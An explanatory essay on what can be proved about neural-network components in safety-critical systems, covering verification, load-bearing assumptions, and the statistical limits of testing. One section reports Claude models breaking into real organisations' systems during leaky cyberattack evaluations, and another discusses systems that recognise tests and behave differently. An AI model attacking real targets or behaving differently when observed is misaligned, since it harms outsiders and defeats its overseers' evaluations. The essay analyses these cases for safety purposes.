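# Proving the assumptions behind machine learning components in safety-critical systems

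## Safety-critical systems with a learned part

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people, seriously damage property or harm the environment. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as the well-known examples. Before such a system goes into service, its makers have to argue that it is safe. That argument rests on assumptions, which are conditions that an analysis takes for granted and that must hold for its conclusion to apply to the real machine. When a component is an ordinary computer program, engineers can sometimes prove such a condition mathematically. More and more often, though, the component is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, and it is almost always a neural network. It is much less clear what anyone can prove about a learned component, and how far a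 proof would support the safety argument.

### From the sensor to the world and back

*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning in products, uses a sidewalk delivery robot as an example. Suppose the robot's camera turns the scene ahead into an array of numbers. A neural network uses the array to estimate the distance to the nearest pedestrian. A controller, usually a hand-written program, turns the estimate into a speed command, and the motors and brakes carry it out. The robot moves, the pedestrian may move too, and the camera records a new scene that depends partly on the network's earlier output. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

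Some invented numbers show how the parts depend on one another. The robot travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop. The controller brakes when the estimated distance falls to 1.5 metres. If the pedestrian stands still and the delay between images is negligible, the robot stops in time as long as the network overestimates the distance by less than half a metre. If wet ground halves the braking force, the stopping distance becomes 2 metres and the robot hits the pedestrian even with a perfect estimate.

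A collision can begin outside the network. The textbook chapter lists several possible causes for a robot going too fast without recognising pedestrians, including a wrong prediction by the pedestrian detector, a misjudged speed for the road conditions, a bug in the speed controller and a fault in the brakes.

The learned component can also do the controller's job. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) study networks meant for a collision-avoidance system on board aircraft. The networks take a handful of quantities as input, such as speeds, angles and the distance to the other aircraft, rather than images, and they output scores for the possible steering advice.

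### What a neural network computes

Mathematically, a neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and the same input always gives the same output. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a graph of small operations, each of which works on the results of earlier ones. Many of these operations only multiply their inputs by constants and add a further constant. Other operations between them make the function nonlinear. Without these, even a very deep network would reduce to a single linear formula. The most popular nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, x), which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0.

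A network with two ReLU units is enough for a working example. It has one input x. The first unit computes a = max(0, x), the second computes b = max(0, 2x − 1), and the output is y = a − b. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, in the shape of a tent. The constants in these formulas are the network's weights and biases, usually just called weights. Larger networks have much the same ingredients. The aircraft networks in *Reluplex* have 300 ReLU units each, and the largest networks already had billions of weights when Albarghouthi wrote in 2021.

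Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from a dataset of m examples, each an input xᵢ with the desired output yᵢ, and from a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how bad the network's output on x is when its weights are θ. A common choice is the squared difference between the output and y. Training then searches for weights that make the average loss small:

(1/m) · [L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₘ, yₘ)]

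Gradient descent, the usual search method, starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them by a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss most steeply, until further steps barely reduce it. The aim is a good enough set of weights, since finding the best set is generally too hard.

Training minimises the average error, and an error that matters for safety can add very little to it. With 10,000 examples, a squared error of 1 on a single example adds only 0.0001 to the average, even if that example shows a child. Inputs outside the dataset do not affect the average at all. Albarghouthi notes that the standard objective also does not include robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, and that networks trained with it are generally not very robust.

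A network's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so a proof about the network applies only to the function those weights define. Retraining produces a different function, for which the old proof may not hold. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that a model that keeps improving in service undermines its verification, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

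### Specification, test and proof

A specification is an exact statement of what a component or system must do, without prescribing how. Albarghouthi writes a network's specification as a precondition that picks out the inputs of interest and a postcondition that the outputs must satisfy. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) expresses the same idea geometrically, as a connected region of the input space and a true-or-false condition on the outputs. The task is to determine whether the condition is true for every input in the region.

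Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In 1949 Alan Turing proved by hand that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer.

The tent-shaped network, written out as a program, has three lines:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 2*x - 1)
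y = a - b
```

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 0.45 for every x from 0 to 1. A tester tries x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and gets 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Every test passes, but the specification is false, because at x = 0.5 the output is 0.5. An input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is called a counterexample. Here every x between 0.45 and 0.55 is a counterexample, so the six evenly spaced tests miss a violation that covers a tenth of the permitted range. A finer grid would have caught this, but no grid comes close to covering the possible inputs when the input is a camera image with many thousands of pixels.

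If the limit is relaxed to 0.5, the specification can be proved in two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then 2x − 1 is not positive, so b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is greater than 0.5, then b = 2x − 1 and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is less than 0.5. These cases cover the whole range, so the specification holds for all of its infinitely many inputs, nearly all of which will never be tested. The proof does not cover inputs outside the precondition, so it does not rule out the output of −1 at x = 2.

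A program called a verifier has to find the proof for networks of useful size. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes complete methods as ending with either a proof or a counterexample, and incomplete methods as sometimes failing to prove a true specification, though any proof they find is valid.

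The three-line program shows how a sound method can still fail to prove a true property. Suppose a verifier tracks only the range of each variable. If x is between 0 and 1, then so are a and b, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This correctly proves that y never exceeds 1, but it cannot prove that y never exceeds 0.5, because the ranges don't record that a and b depend on the same x and that b is 1 only when a is 1 too. The proof by cases kept that connection, but keeping it can take a lot of computation. The problem that Katz and colleagues solve is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case.

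A safety argument needs a sound verifier, even if the verifier is incomplete. An unsound verifier can introduce a false statement into the argument as proved, whereas an incomplete one wastes some time and leaves some true properties unproved.

A specification can cover a whole system or one of its components. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, notes that researchers often define safety as staying inside a safe set of states, for example that a quadrotor never hits the ceiling. That specification describes positions and speeds in a room, whereas a specification for the quadrotor's network describes the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Getting from one to the other requires a model of everything in between.

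### Doing the dangerous task, or guarding against it

In the delivery robot, the network takes part in the dangerous task, since the robot's speed depends on the network's output. Other learned components exist only to prevent harm, such as a detector that halts a machine when a person comes too close, a filter that blocks malicious code, or a monitor that raises an alarm when another component behaves oddly. The ISO/IEC report covers both roles, including AI used inside a safety function and safety functions without AI that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. Following older standards, it defines a safety function as one intended to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The report only describes methods and risks, but a planned technical specification will set requirements for the same two cases, according to the project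 page of DIN, the German standards body.

The question of proof arises in both roles, and Albarghouthi has a specification to fit each. For a network that steers a robot: in every state with an obstacle to the right, the output is not "right". For a network that detects malware: given a known malicious program, every program that is equivalent to it and similar in its text gets the label "malware". A guard of this sort does its damage mainly by missing something, whereas a false alarm usually costs only time. (Usually, because an emergency stop in fast traffic is a hazard of its own.)

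When the learned component performs the task, engineers can sometimes verify an ordinary guard instead of the component. A mechanical limiter that holds the robot to walking pace works whatever the network outputs, so any claim about top speed can be proved by verifying the limiter. The textbook chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and putting limits, redundancy or human oversight around it.

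That is good advice wherever something simpler than a neural network can recognise the danger. A bumper switch can detect that the robot has touched somebody, but detecting that a child is about to step off the kerb takes perception. In practice that means a learned component, so the guard itself needs proof. Such a guard is also awkward to check in service. *Science of Safe AI* points out that run-time monitoring lacks ground truth, because nobody supplies the correct answers to compare against while the system runs.

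### Reliability and safety

A system can be unsafe even if its network never violates its specification. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Brakes that work exactly as designed are reliable, but a car can still hit the one in front if its driver brakes too late.

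The converse case, which the textbook chapter takes from Leveson, is a tank of flammable gas with thin walls and a pressure valve. Thicker walls would burst less often, but at a higher pressure and with a worse explosion. The valve lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous, so the chapter concludes that it can make the system safe even with the less reliable walls. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

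A proof that a network meets its specification is about the strongest reliability result possible, but it still has this limitation. In the robot example, a proof that the distance estimate is never more than half a metre too high would be worth having, but the robot would still run into the pedestrian on wet ground. Safety, unlike proof, also comes in degrees, because the ISO/IEC report defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A proof can remove one source of doubt completely, but the chance of a brake failure still has to be estimated statistically.

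The robot's safety argument therefore needs assumptions about the network and the data behind it, the rest of the machine, pavements and pedestrians, and what counts as harm. These assumptions raise three questions. What does it mean to prove one, when the usual practice is to test it? Since a neural network is a program, why can't the tools that verify ordinary programs be applied to it directly? And which of the assumptions can be proved mathematically?

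## What an assumption is and when a safety argument depends on it

Engineers can only prove things about descriptions, such as an equation for braking or a file of weights, and not about physical things, such as a car on a wet road. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, define an assumption as the link between the two. They study cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, drones and robots in which software controls something physical.

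### From the model to the machine

In the definitions, w stands for the real system, e for the environment it operates in, m for the model that engineers analyse, and x for the files and data they use to design or check the system, such as a training set or a trained network.

An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property that is either true or false of m and x. Someone can establish it at a desk, without any particular machine in view. An operational guarantee, G, is a statement about w and e that observation could show to be false. An assumption, A, is a condition on all four ingredients together, and the letter u stands for the four of them. The rule that connects them is:

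(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, the rule is that if the model and its files have the proved property, and the assumption holds for this model, these files, this machine and this environment, then the machine has the property we want in that environment.

A proof satisfies only the first of the two conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same reservation when it describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

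If the assumption A is false, the rule that A implies G gives no information about the guarantee G, which may still be true by luck or because the design has margin to spare. An investigator who finds a false assumption has therefore found a gap in the safety argument, but still has to determine whether the machine is dangerous. Li and colleagues also call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, which is a stronger claim than their formula makes.

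The definition also requires that an assumption can be true and can be false. If no machine could meet A, the rule would hold for any G, because an implication with an impossible premise is always true. A milder form of this problem occurs in practice. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, warn that engineers can constrain their description of the environment so tightly that the proof succeeds but the product does not work in its actual environment. At the other extreme, Li and colleagues discard statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nobody could say what would violate them. One assumption that meets both requirements is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the data a network receives in use follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it.

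### A car that has to stop

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient case, because the physics fits on one line. The US safety standard in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision and automatically controls the vehicle's service brakes. Suppose a maker wants to show that its car always stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle, and argues from four premises:

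1. The car travels at no more than 15 m/s (54 km/h).
2. The detector, a neural network, reports any stationary obstacle in the car's path by the time it is 30 metres away.
3. The brakes take hold at most 0.5 seconds after the report.
4. From then on the car slows by at least 7 m/s².

During the delay the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres. Braking takes another v²/2a = 225/14 ≈ 16.1 metres. The total is about 23.6 metres, so the car stops with more than 6 metres to spare, and at lower speeds it stops in a shorter distance. This is a complete proof of an abstract guarantee.

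On a wet road the same car may brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 7.5 + 225/8 ≈ 35.6 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. The abstract guarantee still holds, because the model has not changed. But A is false, because it includes the claim that this car on this road brakes at least as hard as the model car. The proof can use 7 m/s² as a premise about the model, but it cannot show that the real tyres achieve that figure on the real asphalt.

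The engineers might respond by working on the neural network, since that is the part people distrust. Suppose they prove that the detector never misses an obstacle within its 30-metre range. The second premise is then certain, but the car still needs 35.6 metres to stop and has only 30. No proof about this detector can remove that shortfall, but cutting the speed to 13 m/s would, because the car would then stop in about 27.6 metres even in the wet.

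As with the delivery robot on wet ground, this collision can happen without any component failing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers judge a component correct under assumed conditions, so their judgment depends on how well they anticipated the real conditions.

### The removal test

A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would make the safety argument fail. We can test for this by removing the assumption from the premises, keeping the others, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Premise 4, the braking figure, is load-bearing. Without it, the car could brake at only 4 m/s² and hit the obstacle while satisfying every other premise, so the conclusion no longer follows.

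The conclusion also depends on the other three premises. But suppose the maker's list had a fifth, that the detector always distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists. The conclusion would hold without it, because the car brakes for both and the stopping distance is the same. Proving this premise could take months of work on the network and would not strengthen the argument.

Removing a premise is different from supposing it false. If the car slows by 6 m/s², premise 4 is false, but the car still stops in time, after about 26.3 metres. Premise 4 is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The car has 22.5 metres left when the brakes take hold, and it stops within that distance if it slows by more than 225/(2 × 22.5) = 5 m/s². If the maker replaces "at least 7" with "more than 5", the argument applies to more roads.

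The same figure happens to appear in the international rule for these systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists a proposed amendment under which the system must command a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s² in an emergency. But the deceleration the car achieves depends on the road, and the amendment sets a minimum road friction in a separate clause.

The term "load-bearing" comes from assumption-based planning, a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) originally called an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans. The report applied this test to the Army's draft doctrine. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces failed, since the plans would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption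 that American long-range weapons would be effective passed, since the doctrine made little sense without them. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". Negation is a sensible test for a plan, but removing the assumption is a better test for a proof, because a proof is either valid without a premise or it isn't.

Dewar also distinguishes load-bearing assumptions from vulnerable ones, which future events could plausibly overturn. When you plan a birthday dinner for your spouse, the assumption that they will turn up is load-bearing but fairly safe. The braking figure is load-bearing both on a dry test track and in a rainy city, but it is vulnerable only in the city.

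Leveson (2015) brought the method, which she credits to RAND, into safety engineering in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. She advises considering whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without trying to estimate the exact probability, because engineers' probability estimates have a poor record. For example, the assumed rate of a dangerous event in the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was one in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

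When the argument is a formal proof, a computer can run the removal test. Ghassabani and colleagues start with a model made up of many separate conditions, and with a safety property that a verifier has already proved about it. The simplest version of their procedure removes one condition at a time and tries to prove the property again, restoring the condition if the proof fails. After one pass, no remaining condition can be removed without the proof failing. This is slow, and it may never finish, because for some models no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds. Their practical algorithm instead works from the proof the verifier has already found.

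In one example, a program applies a function f to its input and its previous output, then adds the absolute value of the result to a running total. The total can never be negative. The procedure discards f because the absolute value is non-negative whatever f computes. If f were a neural network, this property would hold without any assumption about the network.

Testing one assumption at a time can miss assumptions that matter in combination, as the same paper shows with a small logical example. Suppose the braking car has a camera and a laser scanner, and either one alone is enough to detect the obstacle. If the premise that the camera works is removed, the conclusion still follows from the scanner, and vice versa. Neither premise counts as load-bearing, yet the argument fails if both are removed. The argument depends on the claim that at least one of the sensors works, and thick fog can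 defeat both. Leveson gives the independence of backup parts as a common design assumption that has failed in major accidents. The blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well, the site of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, had redundant means of control with a shared cause of failure.

### Five kinds of assumption

To find out what mathematics can contribute, it helps to sort assumptions by the thing that a proof would have to be about.

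| Kind of assumption | Example for the braking car | What a proof would be a proof of |
|---|---|---|
| The network's computation | Slightly brightening an image never makes the detector drop an obstacle | A property of the function that the stored weights define, over a stated set of inputs |
| Data and training | The images behind the detector's measured error rate are a fair sample of those it will meet | A statistical bound that holds if the sampling was as described, or a fact about the training procedure |
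| The rest of the machine | The brake command takes effect within 0.5 seconds | A property of the controller's code or of a model of the hardware |
| The physical world | The car can slow by 7 m/s² | A consequence of a physical model, such as the friction that this deceleration requires |
| What counts as harm | A car that stops short of the obstacle has done no harm | That one written definition of harm follows from another |

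The gap between the model and the real thing varies greatly from row to row. For the network it can be almost nothing, because the car runs a copy of the weights file that the verifier examined. A proof about those weights applies to the car if the copy is exact and the car's processor does the same arithmetic. For the road the gap is large. A physicist can prove from a simple friction model that braking at 7 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.71, and braking at 4 m/s² only about 0.41, but the road's friction on a particular evening has to be measured. Kroll and colleagues add that the real system can easily have more possible behaviours than engineers assume.

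Many assumptions that look like a single claim combine several. Premise 2, that the detector reports every obstacle within 30 metres, depends on the network, but also on the rest of the machine (the lens must be clean) and on the world (there must be enough light, and obstacles must resemble those in the training images). A proof about the network covers only the pixel values that reach it, so someone who claims to have proved premise 2 has usually proved only part of it.

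Assumptions about harm are made earlier, when somebody chooses G, and are not among the four ingredients w, e, m and x. If G is "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle", a car satisfies G even if the car behind runs into it, or if it also brakes hard for every shadow. A draft Indian standard from ARAI, the Automotive Research Association of India, addresses the second problem by warning against false alarms and false braking so frequent that drivers switch the system off and lose its protection. A proof can establish that the car meets the chosen G, and sometimes that one G implies another, but whether G leaves out a harm that matters is a judgement.

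### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues wrote their definitions so that they could count the assumptions and guarantees in published work. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that offer guarantees for cyber-physical systems: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on run-time assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "sensing", "human behaviour" or "timing", for a total of 637 tags in four categories.

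Modelling accounts for 53.8% of the tags, external constraints such as weather and other road users for 19.0%, physical conditions for 18.7%, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. Most of the modelling share comes from two tags, one for properties of the chosen mathematical representation (35.5%) and one for how faithful the model is to the real system (14.3%). The remaining 4% or so comes from the only two tags for neural networks, one for their architecture and one for their regularity, such as a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. No tag is specifically for what counts as harm, although one covers fixed cost maps, which mark what a planner should avoid.

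Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Perception assumptions form a smaller share of the support for safety than for performance or for feasibility, the claim that a workable plan exists. This is surprising, since a car can't avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. Li and colleagues cite a control paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as an exception. That paper guarantees safety only if no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, so a user can check whether a particular sensor meets that limit.

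The 4% has an innocent explanation and a worrying one. Some arguments don't depend on the network at all, like the program that takes an absolute value. In others, the network is in the loop and the proof treats it as, say, a smooth function. The guarantee then depends on these particular weights defining a function that smooth, but the paper may never state this as a claim about the network. Li and colleagues lean towards the worrying explanation, and describe neural networks as mostly hidden inside general modelling assumptions. Their count can't show which explanation is right, because they did not test which assumptions each guarantee could do without. They also acknowledge that their broadest tag may include assumptions that belong elsewhere, that their selection probably over-represents modelling and verification, and that page limits may explain some omissions. The count covers only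 published research, and deployed machines may have better records.

But the removal test works only on premises that somebody has listed. Dewar and colleagues observe that people often recognise implicit assumptions only in retrospect, and give "The enemy cannot possibly approach by that route" as a deadly example. They suggest looking at what a plan does and asking what would have to be true for it to be the right choice.

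### The test networks that were online

An assumption can be listed and still be false. Before releasing an AI model, developers often test how well it can carry out cyberattacks, so they can decide which safeguards it needs. The testers set up a fictional computer network, hide a piece of information in it and instruct the model to break in and find it. They leave off the safeguards that would normally block such behaviour, because they want to measure what the model can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

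The safety argument for the tests depended on containment. If the test network has no connection to the internet, nothing the model does there can reach an outsider. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it had no internet access. In several tests this was false, because a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew. Claude models then broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found three such incidents in July 2026, in a review of 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic says it believes none of this would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended.

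A model might also have provided a second defence by recognising a real target and stopping. One of the models did stop, but only after it had broken in. The testers could hardly have relied on this, because they were testing partly to learn what the model would do. The two defences were not independent either, because the model received the same false assumption in its instructions. In July, Anthropic largely attributed the models' attacks on real systems to their belief that the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, because the explanation had rested on an unchecked assumption about what the models believed. Anthropic now concludes that it inferred too much about their beliefs from what they wrote, and that their reasoning was biased towards the simulation story despite considerable evidence against it.

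A proof that assumed isolation would have remained valid throughout without protecting anyone. Anthropic lists measures that could have exposed the problem sooner, including a careful check of every path to the internet before the tests began.

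## What testing can and cannot establish

One attempt to open a web page from inside Anthropic's test networks would have shown that they had a connection to the internet. A single test can refute an assumption, but confirming one can take far more, and the usual argument for proof starts from that difference:

1. Some failures must be extremely rare.
2. Tests without a failure limit the possible failure rate only in proportion to their number.
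3. Nobody can run more than a limited number of tests.
4. So, for some failures, testing alone cannot show that they are rare enough.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) make this argument about ordinary software. It applies equally to a neural network because it depends only on the numbers of trials and failures, not on how the system works inside.

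### How rare is rare enough

Engineers most often quote the civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is less excessive than it sounds. At that rate, a single system still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

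Strictly, the aviation rule excluded software faults. For these, the certification guidelines of the time relied on good development practice instead of a numerical limit, because no available method could give enough confidence that software met one. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes. The first premise also doesn't hold everywhere. Their example is robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

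### The 3/n rule

Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an upper bound at 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

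If a component completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability p is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore put the bound at about 0.3%, and a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since that claim requires a prior assumption about p.

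The same rule applies to hours of operation. Establishing a bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli get longer times because they require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight and calculate the average wait for one failure. That wait is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

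*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that self-driving cars match them takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

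Testing can support less demanding claims. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, analysts may never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor's shutdown software fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks at one test a minute |
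| Cars crash no more often than reported for US drivers (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million miles | 4 weeks for 100 cars |
| Cars cause no more deaths than US drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| An aircraft system fails at most once per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years for 1,000 copies |

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

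### What a test result takes for granted

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and at its pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the total must have passed 275 million in July. But the 3/n rule is itself an abstract guarantee, a theorem about n identical, independent coin tosses. It applies to the taxis only under several further assumptions, and Waymo's record casts doubt on each.

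The trials have to be representative of real use. Peter Bishop suggested on a safety mailing list that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers. The national death rate covers every kind of road, but Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways.

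Trials also have to be independent. CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that three Waymo taxis entered the same closed section of a freeway near Burlingame in November 2026. All three ran Waymo's software and met the same closure, so counting them as three separate trials would be misleading. Miles driven without incident can also repeat the same conditions. A million miles on dry streets provide very little information about flooded ones, however many cars share the driving.

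The system must also stay the same, because after a change, strictly speaking, n starts again from zero. Waymo paused its freeway service in May, recalled its vehicles in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but the incidents in construction zones recurred. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Developers can try to account for improvement with a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the faults found so far. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a real program and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take an expected 340,000 years.

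Finally, somebody has to judge correctly what counts as a failure. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Whether the 275 million miles were failure-free depends on whether this death counts against the Waymo. A crash count could also leave out incidents that a regulator considers dangerous. Waymo says the freeway encounters on US 101 involved no injury or collision, so a crash count would not include them, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles considered the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

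### Adversaries and systems that recognise a test

The 3/n rule limits the average-case failure probability, which is the chance of failure on an input drawn at random from the test conditions. An attacker, however, can choose the input. Suppose a detector fails on one in a billion images from ordinary roads. A hundred million random tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the fault would rarely matter in ordinary traffic. But an attacker who finds one of those images, and can recreate it with a sticker on a road sign, can cause the failure at will, and no number of random tests can show that no such image exists.

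A proof can show that no input in a stated set causes a failure, so an attacker cannot find one there. This is probably the clearest advantage of proof over testing, but it applies only to inputs in the set. *Science of Safe AI* notes that research on attacks against vision systems often considers only small, mathematically bounded changes to an image, while changes in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

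A system that behaves differently under test also makes the sample unrepresentative, even without an attacker. Let q be its failure probability in tests and r its failure probability in use. After n tests without a failure, we know that q is probably below 3/n, but we know nothing about r. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Such a difference can also be unintended. For example, a network trained partly on computer-generated images may come to depend on a texture that only those images have. A language model has many more cues available, such as an artificial-looking task or a prompt that mentions a simulation. Running more tests with the same cue does not help us estimate r, so testers have to remove the cue or observe the system in real use.

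### Getting more from each test

Simulation is the obvious way to challenge the third premise. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could reach their aviation target after 1.32 years of accelerated testing. This did not help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs every second. But 10,000 simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months.

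The result, however, is a bound on failures in the simulator. Let δ be the largest difference between the simulator and the real world in the probability of any event. Then

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + δ

If δ is one in a thousand, simulation cannot guarantee a failure probability below about one in a thousand for the real system, however many hours it covers. The real system may be far safer, but claiming 10⁻⁹ from simulation requires showing that δ is below 10⁻⁹, which takes as much real-world data as demonstrating 10⁻⁹ directly.

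Stress testing concentrates on the situations where failure is most likely. Let H be the hard situations. The overall failure probability splits into two parts:

p = P(H) · p(failure in H) + P(not H) · p(failure elsewhere)

If hard situations make up one mile in a thousand, n clean miles driven entirely in them limit the first part, the failure rate from hard situations, to 0.001 × 3/n, which is a thousand times lower than 3/n. The second part, the failure rate from ordinary situations, still needs an argument. For a bridge, the argument comes from physics, since a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events. They regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs, which it does very well.

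A proof can sometimes cover conditions that would otherwise need testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified emergency braking system with three distance sensors: a radar whose maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, a laser whose maker guarantees its accuracy in air free of rain and snow, and a camera with a neural network and no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three distances. When both guarantees apply, the median lies between two accurate values or equals one of them, so it is accurate whatever the network outputs. Testing can then concentrate on the remaining conditions. If those made up a tenth of driving (an invented figure), n tests in them without a bad distance estimate would bound the overall rate of bad estimates at 0.3/n instead of 3/n. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees for this system and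 for a drone than they get from testing each as a whole with the same amount of computation. The proof depends on the sensor makers' guarantees being true.

Prior evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a degree of belief and updates it with the test results. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) suppose that an analyst is already 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system. They assume nothing else about the analyst's beliefs, and use the beliefs consistent with that 90% that give the least favourable answer. Those beliefs assign the remaining 10% probability to a death rate just above that of human drivers.

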